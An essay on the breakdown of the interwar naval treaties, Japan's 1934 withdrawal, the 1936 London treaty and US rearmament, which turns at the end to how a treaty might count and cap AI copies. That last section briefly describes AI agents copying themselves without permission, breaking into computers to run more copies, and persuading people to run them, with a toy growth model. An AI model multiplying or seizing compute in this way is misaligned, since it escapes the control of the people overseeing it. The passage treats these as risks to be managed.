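| stops building below its limits | Japan stays near equality in modern ships but can add few | Japan can overtake it |
| builds up to its limits | Japan falls to 60–70 percent | Japan can stay above 70 percent, if it can pay |
| builds as much as it can afford | the treaty forbids this | Japan falls far below 60 percent |

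Leaving was better for Japan in the first two cases and much worse in the third, which could happen only if the treaty ended. Katō Tomosaburō had expected the third case. Grew believed the navy had based its policy on the first, in which the Americans would never build even to treaty strength. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes the same bet. Japan's naval leaders knew that American industry was much larger than their own, but thought its size would matter little if American politicians would not use it.

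The evidence of the previous twelve years supported them, but Congress had kept spending low while Japan was cooperating, and Japan was about to stop.

It was also unclear whether Japan could pay for the second case. By Grew's figures, the army and navy took about 47 percent of the national budget for 1935–36, and the national debt in 1936 would equal 93 percent of the estimated national income for 1930. He predicted that Japan would never invite a race and would seek a compromise once it saw the American programme completed. Japan had not sought a compromise by the time the treaties ended two years later, but the American programme was still far from complete.

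### Four explanations for the withdrawal

Japan's public reason for leaving was resentment of the unequal ratio. Many Japanese saw 5:5:3 as a sign that Britain and the United States considered them inferior, and they resented it enough to make compromise dangerous for politicians. This resentment explains why leaving was popular better than it explains why Japan decided to leave. The ratio was as unequal in 1922, when Japan signed the treaty, as it was in 1934. The British preamble would have removed the insult, but Japan still insisted on a common limit in tons. A defender of this explanation could reply that being declared equal while limited to a fleet 60 percent as large would have been another insult, and the navy would certainly have called it one in its pamphlets.

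A changed view of security fits the dates better. Between the London treaty and its notice of withdrawal, Japan occupied Manchuria and claimed a special responsibility for order in East Asia. To control northern China against American wishes, it needed a navy that could keep the Americans away, which it had not needed in Katō Tomosaburō's time. Japan's expansion also made the United States less willing to accept a new bargain. Davis cited "the situation in the Far East" when he refused any change that would make the United States less secure. But the General Staff had demanded 70 percent since 1907, so its dislike of the ratio cannot have begun with the occupation of Manchuria, which gave the old demand a new purpose and more supporters.

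Changes in domestic politics determined whether that demand became policy. In 1921 a navy minister with great authority silenced Katō Kanji, and in 1930 a prime minister overruled him. By 1934 assassins had killed or intimidated several of the civilians who might have resisted, Ōsumi had removed the officers who might have supported them, and the General Staff had the most influence over the size of the fleet. Okada supported limits in 1930 but gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, which is good evidence that the change went beyond individuals. However, politics alone does not explain why the officers who prevailed thought leaving would make Japan stronger.

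The navy's calculation about shipbuilding explains why it wanted to leave the treaty, and why it wanted to do so by the end of 1936, before the Americans could finish their ships. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, concludes that leaving was strategically rational for the navy, then asks why the government accepted such a risk. It seems right to treat these as separate questions. The navy acted largely on its estimate of relative strength, and the government went along because the officers and ministers who disputed that estimate had lost power.

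Emotion influenced the estimate. Grew noticed that Japanese naval authorities and newspapers insisted the country could not defend itself with less than parity, while boasting that its fleet could easily defeat the American one. These claims contradicted each other, but both helped the case for leaving.

### Would parity or a higher ratio have kept Japan in?

A 10:7 battleship ratio in 1921 might have made the treaties easier to defend in Japan, because officers who had received the share they asked for would have found it harder to call the treaty a disaster. But Katō Kanji had regarded even that share as a concession, and the navy's opposition grew more violent when Japan came close to it in 1930.

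By 1934 it was probably too late to keep Japan in the treaty by offering it a higher ratio, because its delegates rejected ratios of any kind. Japan did ask for parity, and if Britain and the United States had accepted a common upper limit, the Japanese government could hardly have walked out, at least not in January 1936. But the two countries could have met the demand only by scrapping much of their fleets or by letting Japan build up to their level. Either would have left them weaker than Japan in Asia, where Japan was already expanding.

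Even parity might not have satisfied the navy. In October 1934, the month its delegates proposed to limit battleships, its General Staff asked designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns, which the treaty forbade. Planners hoped to build ships so large that an American equivalent could not pass through the Panama Canal. A ceiling on total tonnage would have allowed such ships only if there were no limit on the size of each one. The navy may have expected the other powers to refuse its proposal.

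Maurer and Maurer argue instead that Britain and Japan accepted limits in 1921 because they feared an American fleet, and that Japanese leaders rejected the limits in the 1930s because that fear had faded. If they are right, a larger share for Japan would have confirmed the impression that the United States was weak. Grew thought so at the time. When an American senator proposed parity to avoid a war, Grew complained that such statements encouraged the expansionists, and he asked for a fleet at full treaty strength.

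The Vinson–Trammell Act counts against their argument, because it publicly promised to build that fleet and Japan still gave notice nine months later. An earlier programme, when the Treaty Faction still ran the Navy Ministry, might equally have helped the officers who said that America would build or those who said that it was preparing to attack.

### What each side could do with two years' notice

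After Japan gave notice, the limits stayed in force for 24 months, and all the powers could use that time to prepare. Japan could not lay down a new battleship, but it could design one. Its designers worked through 1935 and 1936 on the ships with 18-inch guns, and Japan did not have to report this work because the treaty's reporting duty did not cover designs. Rivals could not see the design work, so the notice period gave them warning only of construction.

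The United States had the simpler task because it could still build up to limits that Japan had already reached in several classes. Every cruiser or carrier it finished before 1937 improved its position without breaking any rule. Like Britain, it could also prepare its own battleship designs.

Diplomats had two years to find a replacement. Davis had wanted the United States to stress in public that the treaties would stay in force until the end of 1936, and to hope for a new agreement before then. After the walkout, Roosevelt still favoured keeping total tonnage within the existing limits, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them, according to the State Department's summary of a January 1936 telegram. The other powers would not agree to totals. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that limited only the size and guns of each ship and required them to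 exchange building plans.

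## Rearmament after the caps and the dispute over what they achieved, 1937 to today

The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed on 25 March 1936 contained no totals or ratios, so each country could build as many warships as it wanted. Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, refused to sign. The three signatories hoped to stop ships from getting bigger even if they could not limit their number, and they left the treaty open for Japan and Italy to join later.

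### Limits on single ships and advance notice

The text, NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, was to stay in force until the end of 1942. These were its main limits:

| New ships | Largest size | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons | 14-inch, or 16-inch if any Washington signatory had not accepted 14-inch by 1 April 1937 |
| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 tons | 6.1-inch |
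| Cruisers | 8,000 tons | 6.1-inch |
| Submarines | 2,000 tons | 5.1-inch |

Nobody could start building a warship of between 8,000 and 17,500 tons before 1943, apart from carriers and support ships. This ended the building of treaty cruisers and ruled out copies of Germany's "pocket battleships", which carried 11-inch guns on hulls not much larger than a treaty cruiser's.

Each government had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to report the ship's displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft. If it changed the design, it had to report the change and wait another four months. Rivals had learned much less under the 1930 treaty, and only after work had begun.

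The treaty had several escape clauses. A signatory at war could suspend its obligations. Under Article 25, the escalator clause, a signatory could exceed the size and gun limits if an outside power authorised, built or bought a ship that broke them. Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances, but the governments had given up control of numbers, so a signatory could not complain about how much another was building within the limits.

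Britain did have one ratio, with Germany. In the Anglo-German agreement of 18 June 1935, Germany accepted a navy 35 percent as large as Britain's, measured class by class, except that it could have 45 percent in submarines and, in some circumstances, as many as Britain. Experts in both countries thought Germany could not reach 35 percent before 1942, and it was still far below that level when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. The ratio therefore did little to limit the German navy's total size. It was more useful to Britain in pushing Germany towards building a smaller version of the British fleet, which the Admiralty thought would be easier to defeat than a fleet of submarines and fast raiders built to attack merchant ships.

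### Japan's silence and the escalator clause

The 14-inch gun limit failed within about a year. In 1937 Britain planned to ask Japan to accept the limit and avoid doing anything that would make the other powers use the escalator clause, according to a telegram in the collection of the U.S. State Department's Office of the Historian. Japan refused, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington limits ended. It kept 14-inch guns for them because designing new ones would have taken about 18 months. The United States had started later and could still change its design, so it gave its *North Carolina* class 16-inch guns. Of the three largest naval powers, only Britain, which had proposed the 14-inch gun, fitted it to new battleships.

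The size limit lasted a year longer. In February 1938 the three signatories asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Time reported that they had heard of 46,000-ton ships. A New York Times story, included in *Strong Cruisers* on Papers Past, put the figure at 43,000 tons and reported a belief in Washington that Japan wanted one or two of them "largely for show purposes". American naval experts worried more about rumours of large Japanese cruisers.

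Japan replied before the deadline but gave no figures. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan saw no logic in treating its silence as evidence of oversized ships, and it offered to discuss limits on total tonnage instead. The National Library of New Zealand reported that Japanese naval circles later said a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy. Japan's position made some sense, because a treaty that limits each ship but not the total favors the richest party, which can always build more ships. Japan could not outbuild its rivals, so its best hope was to surprise them with better ships.

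By then the battleship *Yamato* had been under construction at Kure for three months.

The American chargé in London reported that the Japanese ambassador there had called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances would make escalation unnecessary (*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). The British wanted Japan to state that it was not building, and did not intend to build, any ship outside the limits. They also wanted the maximum tonnage and gun calibre for each class, but were willing to keep the figures from the public. Japan could not truthfully have given the first assurance, and the British officials did not expect the talks to succeed.

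Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, wanted to escalate but doubted that he had the legal grounds. Article 25 applied only if an outside power had a ship over the limits, and Hull wrote on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He thought the real threat to American security was Japan's refusal to provide information, and he preferred to rely on Article 26. But that article let a signatory depart only from its announced building programme and did not mention the limits on size, so the treaty had no clause that allowed larger ships in response to such a refusal.

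The governments solved the problem by wording their notes carefully. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull suggested saying that Japan's silence left them no alternative but to accept the reports. France had told the others that it could not confirm the reports, and it dreaded the cost of larger ships. It announced that it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Britain and the United States published their notes on 1 April, and Japan let it be known that it would not reply, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938).

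The treaty gave the signatories three months to consult before the limits lapsed. Hull wanted no upper limit on battleship size, while Britain wanted a low one. On 30 June they agreed on 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that this was the lowest figure all would accept (Hansard, 1938). Britain added that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, and Germany signed a similar protocol.

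The escalator clause thus let three governments act on a suspicion they could not prove. They were right about the violation but underestimated its size. *Yamato* carried 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons in the treaty's standard condition, 19,000 tons more than the new ceiling. The three governments raised the limit less than five months after first questioning Japan, but the first American battleship of 45,000 tons, *Iowa*, did not enter service until February 1943.

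### How long it took to exceed the limits

The table gives building times for some of the ships that the main Pacific rivals started after the limits ended.

| Ship | Ordered | Keel laid | Entered service | Months from keel to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yamato*, Japanese battleship | 1937 | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 |
| *North Carolina*, American battleship | 1937 | October 1937 | April 1941 | 41 |
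| *South Dakota*, American battleship | 1938 | July 1939 | March 1942 | 32 |
| *Iowa*, American battleship | 1939 | June 1940 | February 1943 | 32 |
| *Shōkaku*, Japanese carrier | 1937 | December 1937 | August 1941 | 44 |
| *Hornet*, American carrier | 1939 | September 1939 | October 1941 | 25 |
| *Essex*, American carrier | 1940 | April 1941 | December 1942 | 20 |

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 and commissioned *Yamato* on 16 December 1941, almost seven years later. The notice period lasted two years, workers laid the keel ten months after it ended, and construction took just over four years. The treaty allowed three years for building a battleship, which implied a total of about five years from notice to commissioning.

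Every battleship in the table took more than two years to build. A rival that waited for the first new Japanese keel before ordering its own ships would still have had time to finish them, if it learned of the keel and reacted quickly. In battleships the United States did not have to react, because it laid down *North Carolina* eight days before *Yamato* and finished her eight months sooner.

Japan benefited sooner from exceeding its old limit on carriers. *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku* entered service in August and September 1941, and that December they were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. Together they added more than 51,000 tons to a carrier force that had already used most of Japan's old allowance.

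An even faster method was to prepare while the limits still applied. In the mid-1930s Japan laid down submarine tenders, support ships that the treaties did not count, and designed them for quick conversion into carriers. It converted one into the carrier *Zuihō* in about a year and had her in service by the end of 1940. The notice period gave no protection against this, because Japan had done the slow part of the work, building the hull and engines, while the ship was still a tender. But *Zuihō* was small, and Japan had only a few ships like her.

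Japan's rivals thus had plenty of warning. The United States spent much of the time building up to the old ceilings, and Congress did not raise them until May 1938, more than three years after Japan's notice. A longer notice period would probably not have changed this, because the delay came from politics in Washington. Maurer and Maurer also argue this, writing that after Japan walked out in 1936, Roosevelt at first tried to draw it back into negotiations by holding down American shipbuilding.

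### The American acts of 1938 and 1940

Congress then passed three laws with the same title in just over two years. The first was *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1938), dated 17 May. It started from the tonnages in the Washington and London treaties, as later laws had amended them, although Japan had rejected the treaty ceilings two years earlier. It raised the tonnage by 30 percent for carriers and 20 percent for every other class. The act also authorised the president to suspend building if the powers reached a new treaty on naval limits.

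The act of 14 June 1940, by contrast, was mainly for carriers and cruisers. It also declared that the definitions of ship types in expired treaties no longer governed American statutes. After the fall of France, Admiral Harold Stark, the navy's professional head, asked on 17 June for $4 billion to enlarge the fleet by 70 percent. The next day, after less than an hour of debate, the House of Representatives voted 316 to 0 for $8.55 billion, according to *The Georgia Swamp Fox That Fathered the Two Ocean Navy Carl Vinson* (2014) on the naval blog theleansubmariner. The act of 19 July 1940 followed.

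| Authorised tons | Before May 1938 | Added May 1938 | Added June 1940 | Added July 1940 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 105,000 | none | 385,000 | 1,015,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 40,000 | 79,500 | 200,000 | 454,500 |
| Cruisers | 343,770 | 68,754 | 66,500 | 420,000 | 899,024 |
| Destroyers | 190,000 | 38,000 | none | 250,000 | 478,000 |
| Submarines | 68,298 | 13,658 | 21,000 | 70,000 | 172,956 |
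| All classes | 1,262,068 | 265,412 | 167,000 | 1,325,000 | 3,019,480 |

The July act alone authorised about 1.7 times the total tonnage that the treaties had allowed Japan across all classes. In two years Congress had multiplied the authorised fleet by 2.4, but most of the newly authorised ships were years from completion.

Historians often quote the Japanese navy's estimates that Japan's strength would be about 70 percent of America's at the end of 1941, 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. After leaving the treaties, the navy had reached the ratio it had wanted since 1907, but it could expect to keep it for about a year.

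The balance in the Pacific was even better for Japan, because the United States had moved part of its fleet to the Atlantic. In early December 1941 Japan had ten battleships, with *Yamato* about to join them, against nine in the American Pacific Fleet. It also had six large carriers to the Pacific Fleet's three.

In a September 1941 government paper, which Costlow quotes, Japanese officials warned that American naval preparations would overtake Japan's strength "after next autumn". They concluded that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. This forecast helps explain why Japan attacked when it did, although American economic pressure, including that summer's oil cutoff, was another reason for haste.

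The estimates for later years were roughly right about the trend. By the end of the war the United States had commissioned 17 carriers of the *Essex* class. Japan had completed four large purpose-built carriers since Pearl Harbor, along with several conversions. *Yamato* and her sister *Musashi* achieved very little. *Yamato* did shell American escort carriers and destroyers off Samar in October 1944, so Hoffman is wrong that neither ship ever fired on an Allied warship. American aircraft sank *Musashi* that month and *Yamato* the following April.

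### Did the treaty stop a race?

Neither the United States nor Japan laid down a battleship between February 1922, when the Washington treaty was signed, and October 1937. While the treaty was in force, the five signatories laid down a total of eight: two British, four French and two Italian. In 1921 the three largest navies had 26 new capital ships being built or on order, and Japan was planning eight more. Britain and the United States had threatened each other with naval superiority for several years, but after 1922 they never again came close to a battleship race.

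Under the proposal of November 1921, the United States was to give up about 63 percent of its capital-ship tonnage, Japan 60 percent and Britain 49 percent. These figures count finished and unfinished ships but exclude the eight that Japan had only planned. They do not support an older complaint in the American navy that only the United States made a large sacrifice. U.S. Naval Institute's *Genesis Modern Navy* (1966) makes this complaint, describing the scrapping of 800,000 tons of American ships "without any comparable sacrifice" by the other signatories.

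Costlow makes a better objection, that the caps only confirmed what governments had already decided. When Katō Tomosaburō heard of the American invitation, he said that there was no chance of building the eight-eight fleet and that he wanted to scrap it when he could. During the conference, senior officers in Tokyo told him that Japan obviously could not compete with the United States in numbers.

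But a government that wants to stop racing may still keep going if its rivals do. Maurer and Maurer record that Henry Cabot Lodge, who helped to plan the conference, did not for a moment believe that Japan or Britain would accept the American proposal. Lloyd George stayed at home partly because he expected the conference to fail. If the governments had already decided to stop, two politicians this well informed should have expected an agreement. It seems more likely that each government wanted to stop only if the others did, and that the treaty let them stop together.

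### Did it weaken the countries that kept it?

The most serious criticism concerns the 1930s. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argues that arms limits restrained the democracies more than Japan, because voters and legislatures in the democracies took the agreements as a reason to build less. Costlow agrees, and writes that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish, while the Admiralty found it awkward to ask for carriers when politicians hoped for deeper cuts. He also quotes the naval historian John Maurer, who thinks Britain and the United States made a serious strategic blunder by trying to prolong the treaties after the political situation had changed.

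British industry provides some evidence for this. Firms had almost no battleships to build, so they closed shipyards and gun and armour works, and the Depression closed more. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had to buy some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia. The building holiday caused part of this loss by removing the orders that had kept the most specialised plants open.

Hoffman doubts that the treaties made the western navies any smaller. In his view, the limits held back Japan, the one country that wanted to build. He notes that Herbert Hoover did not ask Congress for any new ships during his presidency. Congress provided no construction money for 1932 and 1933, although the treaties allowed a good deal of building. Hoffman also notes that in 1930 and 1931, when a liberal government was complying with the London treaty, Japan's building programmes fell to their lowest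 point since the First World War.

Each side's own arguments are hard to reconcile. If Congress would have built nothing anyway, as Hoffman says, the treaty saved the United States little money. Costlow says that arms control mostly reflects decisions states have already made, yet he blames it for keeping Britain and the United States from rearming. Both of his claims could be true if the treaty reflected politics at first and people kept planning around it after the politics changed. That fits Britain in the early 1930s fairly well, but it fits the United States less well, because the ceilings also gave supporters of a larger navy a target. In 1934 Congress authorised a fleet "up to treaty strength" when it would probably not have accepted a figure chosen by admirals, and in 1938 it calculated most of its increases as a percentage of the same ceilings.

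It is also hard to blame the caps for how slowly the United States rearmed after 1936, since limits on total tonnage no longer applied. The 1936 treaty allowed it as many 35,000-ton battleships as it could afford, but public opinion was against involvement in foreign wars.

The known violations gave Japan about one extra cruiser and Italy some heavier ships that it used badly, which is weak support for the charge that the treaties rewarded cheats. Once free of the limits, Japan gained more by hiding the size of its battleship *Yamato*. Even that gain was slight, because the United States would have struggled to build a larger ship that could still pass through the Panama Canal.

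### The conditions behind the bargain of 1922

Most of the historians agree that the 1922 treaty depended on circumstances that it did not create and could not preserve. Maurer and Maurer emphasise the pressure on all three governments at home to spend less, and British and Japanese fear of what the United States might build. The Japanese prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told the Diet that the conference would leave "a little surplus for the future". Austen Chamberlain thought the Americans were sure to outstrip Britain in a race, and Katō thought Japan was "simply not up to it".

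Other conditions also favoured the treaty. Germany and Russia were out of the competition, so five governments could settle the matter among themselves. Ministers could still overrule admirals, and none of the three largest naval powers was then trying to take territory that another was determined to defend. By 1936 all of this had changed. Germany was rearming, the Japanese navy controlled its own policy, and the Japanese army was in Manchuria.

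Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) gives the negotiators more credit for the political calm. Goldman argues that the Washington conference succeeded because it settled political disputes in the Pacific as well as limiting ships, and that later conferences did badly because they treated limits as a technical matter of ratios and guns. The record supports her on 1922, when Hughes would not discuss a freeze on bases without a wider political agreement. It is less clear that better diplomacy could have saved the system in the 1930s, because Japan broke the Nine-Power Treaty on China, which already covered the main political dispute.

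The treaty reduced what the Japanese and American navies could do in the western Pacific, but it did not change how they viewed each other. Costlow cites Asada's observation that, ironically, Japan's official defence policy adopted the idea of an inevitable war with the United States just when the treaty had made it hard for either fleet to attack the other.

Maurer and Maurer recommend military strength as the way to get future agreements, because fear of American power helped to produce the 1922 treaty. Their own account suggests that strength does not always work. In 1940 the United States authorised a far larger fleet than the one Japan had feared in 1921, but Japan's leaders, as Maurer and Maurer acknowledge, still refused to compromise and went to war before the ships were ready. Japan had different leaders by then, and they thought they had a short period in which they could win.

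### The caps and the aircraft carrier

People sometimes credit the treaty with the rise of the aircraft carrier, which none of its negotiators intended. American officers used the converted battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* to learn how to operate dozens of aircraft from one ship. Hoffman thinks that all three of the largest navies spent more on carriers than they otherwise would have, because they could not spend the money on battleships.

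The caps gave the navies an early start on carriers, but the admirals' preference for battleships hardly changed. Hoffman notes that the Vinson–Trammell Act of 1934 provided for seven battleships and one carrier. Even in July 1940, Congress authorised almost twice as much tonnage in capital ships as in carriers. The navy ordered seven battleships under the 1940 act but completed none, mainly because it found during the war that it needed carriers, escorts and landing craft sooner.

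Britain had the same allowance of carrier tonnage as the United States but fell behind in naval aviation during the 1920s and 1930s. Historians usually blame the Royal Air Force, which controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the period and gave them low priority. The cap on battleships was therefore not enough to produce a strong carrier force.

Improvements in aircraft mattered more. In 1922 carriers launched slow biplanes that could do little damage to a battleship. By 1941 they launched monoplanes that could carry a heavy torpedo or bomb 200 miles. The treaties did not limit aircraft, and engineers would have improved them with or without limits on battleships. Because of the caps, navies probably gained experience with large carriers some years earlier, and better aircraft then made that experience valuable.

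### Did building pile up behind the caps?

Another claim is that a cap only postpones building, so that the ships come all at once when it ends. Events in 1937 seem to support this. Britain, the United States and Japan laid down no battleships between the end of 1922 and the end of 1936, then laid down seven in 1937, five of them British. Their old ships were wearing out at the same time, and designers had had years to prepare replacements.

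However, the three navies did not catch up with the original Washington schedule, which allowed them to start 39 replacement battleships between 1931 and 1939. By the end of 1939 they had started only 14: seven British, five American and two Japanese. The navies never built many of the ships that the longer building holiday agreed in London had cancelled. Some of the capacity to build battleships had also disappeared, which slowed rearmament.

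The timing of the largest American increase also points to a cause other than the end of the caps. It came in the summer of 1940, three and a half years after the limits expired and within weeks of the French defeat. If the caps had been holding back a store of ships, the increase should have come in 1937, when there was only a small burst of battleships. Hoffman attributes rearmament to the aggression of Japan, Germany and Italy, and the dates support this for the United States. Congress ordered most of the fleet that won the Pacific war because of events that the treaties had neither caused nor delayed.

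## What an AI copy limit would count and how it could be checked

People who want to limit the number of AI copies argue that more copies give a state more economic and military power, and that unlimited copying favours whichever systems multiply fastest. A limit that addresses one of these concerns may do little about the other, so the reason for the limit affects what the parties would have to count.

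### Why limit the number of copies

The argument about national weight starts from how easily AI systems can be copied. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with the hardware can reproduce software quickly and exactly, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. The number of digital minds, their term for such systems, could therefore grow exponentially until something else stops it. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* lists massive economic growth among the likely results.

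Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Each employee would then have AI systems doing the work of another 99 or 999 people. A state with many such companies could move some of that AI labour into weapons design or cyberattacks.

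Copies may not add up as neatly as battleship tonnage, because copies of one model share its blind spots and some jobs can't be divided into parts. But having more copies does seem to help. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites tests in which coordinated teams of AI agents exploited software vulnerabilities better than a single agent did. It also reports that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved problem about the equations of fluid flow. That figure covers one company's work on one problem, so the total number of copies in use must be higher.

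How fast AI systems multiply affects which ones end up running. Suppose two systems start with equal numbers of copies, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months. After a year, the faster one has multiplied by 4,096 and the slower one by 64, so the faster one makes up more than 98 percent of all copies. This can happen without anyone choosing it. The faster system may have spread because it was useful, was good at persuading people to run it, or copied itself without permission.

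Crawley and Tanaka model agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents:

Change in numbers per round = N × (κ × p − μ)

A group of N agents tries together to get more computers and succeeds with probability p. After a success, each agent adds an average of κ new ones, and each round a fraction μ of the agents is lost. With invented values of 0.5 for κ and 0.1 for μ, the group grows on average only if p is above 0.2. If ten agents succeed 10 percent of the time, their numbers shrink by 5 percent a round. If a thousand agents working together succeed 40 percent of the time, their numbers grow by 10 percent a round, even though no single agent has become more capable.

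Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim it makes precise predictions. It assumes that there are always enough computers to steal and that larger groups are no easier to catch. Still, it gives a reason to worry about how many agents work together as well as how capable each one is.

A ceiling on each state's total number of AI copies would address the argument about national weight. It would do less to limit multiplication, because the fastest-spreading system could still take up a state's whole allowance, and a treaty would not restrain agents that steal computers. Crawley and Tanaka instead propose "population pacing", in which developers enlarge groups of agents step by step in controlled settings and measure how their hacking ability grows.

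In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises people who want strong limits on reproduction to prevent selection pressure, and he doubts that governments could manage the cultural drift that would follow. He also likens keeping digital minds servile to slavery. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, a copy limit would resemble a limit on births as much as it resembles the treaty's limit on battleships.

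### How the naval treaty entered the AI debate

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft pact, led by the United States and China, that would ban training AI models above a set amount of computing. The pact would not limit how many copies of existing models a state could run. The paper cites the Washington treaty, which made navies scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. A footnote adds that the treaty listed those ships by name. The same footnote appears in an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It).

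The draft, however, has no scrap list. Listing AI copies to delete would achieve nothing, because the owner could start new ones. A list of chips to destroy would make more sense, but the draft lets states keep their chips and requires a register of them instead. Within 120 days, each state would have to report the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues compare these reporting rules with the ship inventories and replacement notices of 1922. A retired chip would count as working until the agreement's technical body had certified its destruction.

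The naval treaty remains a minor precedent in this literature. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes it in a survey of how arms-control and environmental agreements end. In a talk on his proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher drew on the treaties covering nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

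Opponents of an AI treaty cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a warning. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that Japan gained by leaving the treaty after its rivals had reorganised their navies around the limits. The paper dates Japan's unrestricted building from 1934, but Japan only gave notice of withdrawal that year and did not lay down the battleship *Yamato* until late 1937.

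R Street Institute's stronger claim is that "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." Its reason is that nobody can count a model's parameters (the numbers in its file) in a way that tracks what the model can do. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. They call it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" methods to AI, because computing time, model files and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (By their own note, Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.)

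A treaty could count chips, even though R Street Institute may well be right about parameters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing used on a model and its scores on standard tests. Computing need not be a perfect measure, since tonnage was only a rough measure of fighting strength. The paper argues that states can control chips directly, unlike algorithms or data. The strict export controls that Dodge and Hochberg propose also depend on knowing where chips go.

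AI therefore has a unit of size, but it is less stable than the ton. The correlation concerns the computing used to train a model, which differs from the number of copies a state can run afterwards. Scher and colleagues also note that the capability of models trained with a given amount of computing rises rapidly as developers improve their algorithms and data. Shipbuilders also got more out of each ton, but slowly enough for governments to fix a ceiling for fifteen years.

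### What counts as one copy

Crawley and Tanaka offer a definition that a treaty could start from. They count active AI systems rather than machines, processes or requests to a model, and they count a controller and the subagents it directs as one unit if they act as one system. This definition suits a model of population growth, but it would be easy for states to exploit in a treaty. OpenAI's 10,000 agents might count as 10,000 copies or as one, depending on how closely a controller tied them together, so a state near its limit could add a controller and report one copy.

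If every subagent counted separately, operators could run fewer of them and give each one more work. Software can switch one copy among ten jobs, and a server can handle many users' requests at once with one set of the model's weights in memory. The parties would have to decide whether such a server is running one copy or many, and whether a copy waiting for a reply counts as running. A small model that sorts email would also count as much as the largest model designing experiments, unless the agreement limited the models too.

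*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something close to a working count of copies, though for organisations and their agents rather than rival states. An agent would have to register each copy when it is made. A written policy would set in advance how many copies the agent may create and which models and machines they may run on, because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide case by case.

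Such a register would resemble the treaty's lists of named ships, but its entries would change far more often. A battleship could stay on its list for twenty years. If an operator kept 10,000 copies running day and night and each lasted an hour, the register would gain 240,000 entries a day. The proposal also allows an organisation to make registered agents report any unregistered ones they encounter. That might help a company control its own systems, but a rival government could not rely on it, because the suspected state would control the reporting agents.

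### Chips, operations and tokens

A limit on hardware could use the H100-equivalent, which rates any AI chip against the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Like standard displacement, the unit leaves some things out, and designers could improve what it doesn't count. For example, it ignores memory, which often limits how many copies a chip can serve. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A state at its limit could replace a million H100s with a million H200s and get 76 percent more memory for running copies without exceeding the limit.

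The draft deals with part of this problem. Its earlier version measured clusters by speed alone and required monitoring of any above 16 H100-equivalents. The later version also counts memory, so a cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes) would need monitoring even if its chips were slow.

Scher and colleagues set the exemption at 16 chips partly because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training. The same exemption would leave a larger gap in a copy limit, because copies with separate tasks can run far apart, while training requires chips to exchange data constantly. If each copy needed eight chips, a thousand exempt sites of 16 chips could run 2,000 copies. The draft forbids states from breaking up clusters to escape monitoring, but inspectors would still have to find the smaller clusters.

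Operations measure the computing that chips actually do, rather than the capacity measured in H100-equivalents. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. This is a qualitative limit, like the 35,000-ton limit on a single battleship. To limit copies, the parties would have to cap the total operations each state performs in a day or a month. A million H100s running at half their top speed perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations a day.

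Operators could try to get more out of such an allowance by using simpler number formats. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so its owner might argue that each 8-bit operation should count as half. The draft prevents this in training by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Operators could still get around the cap with better algorithms, which achieve more with each operation.

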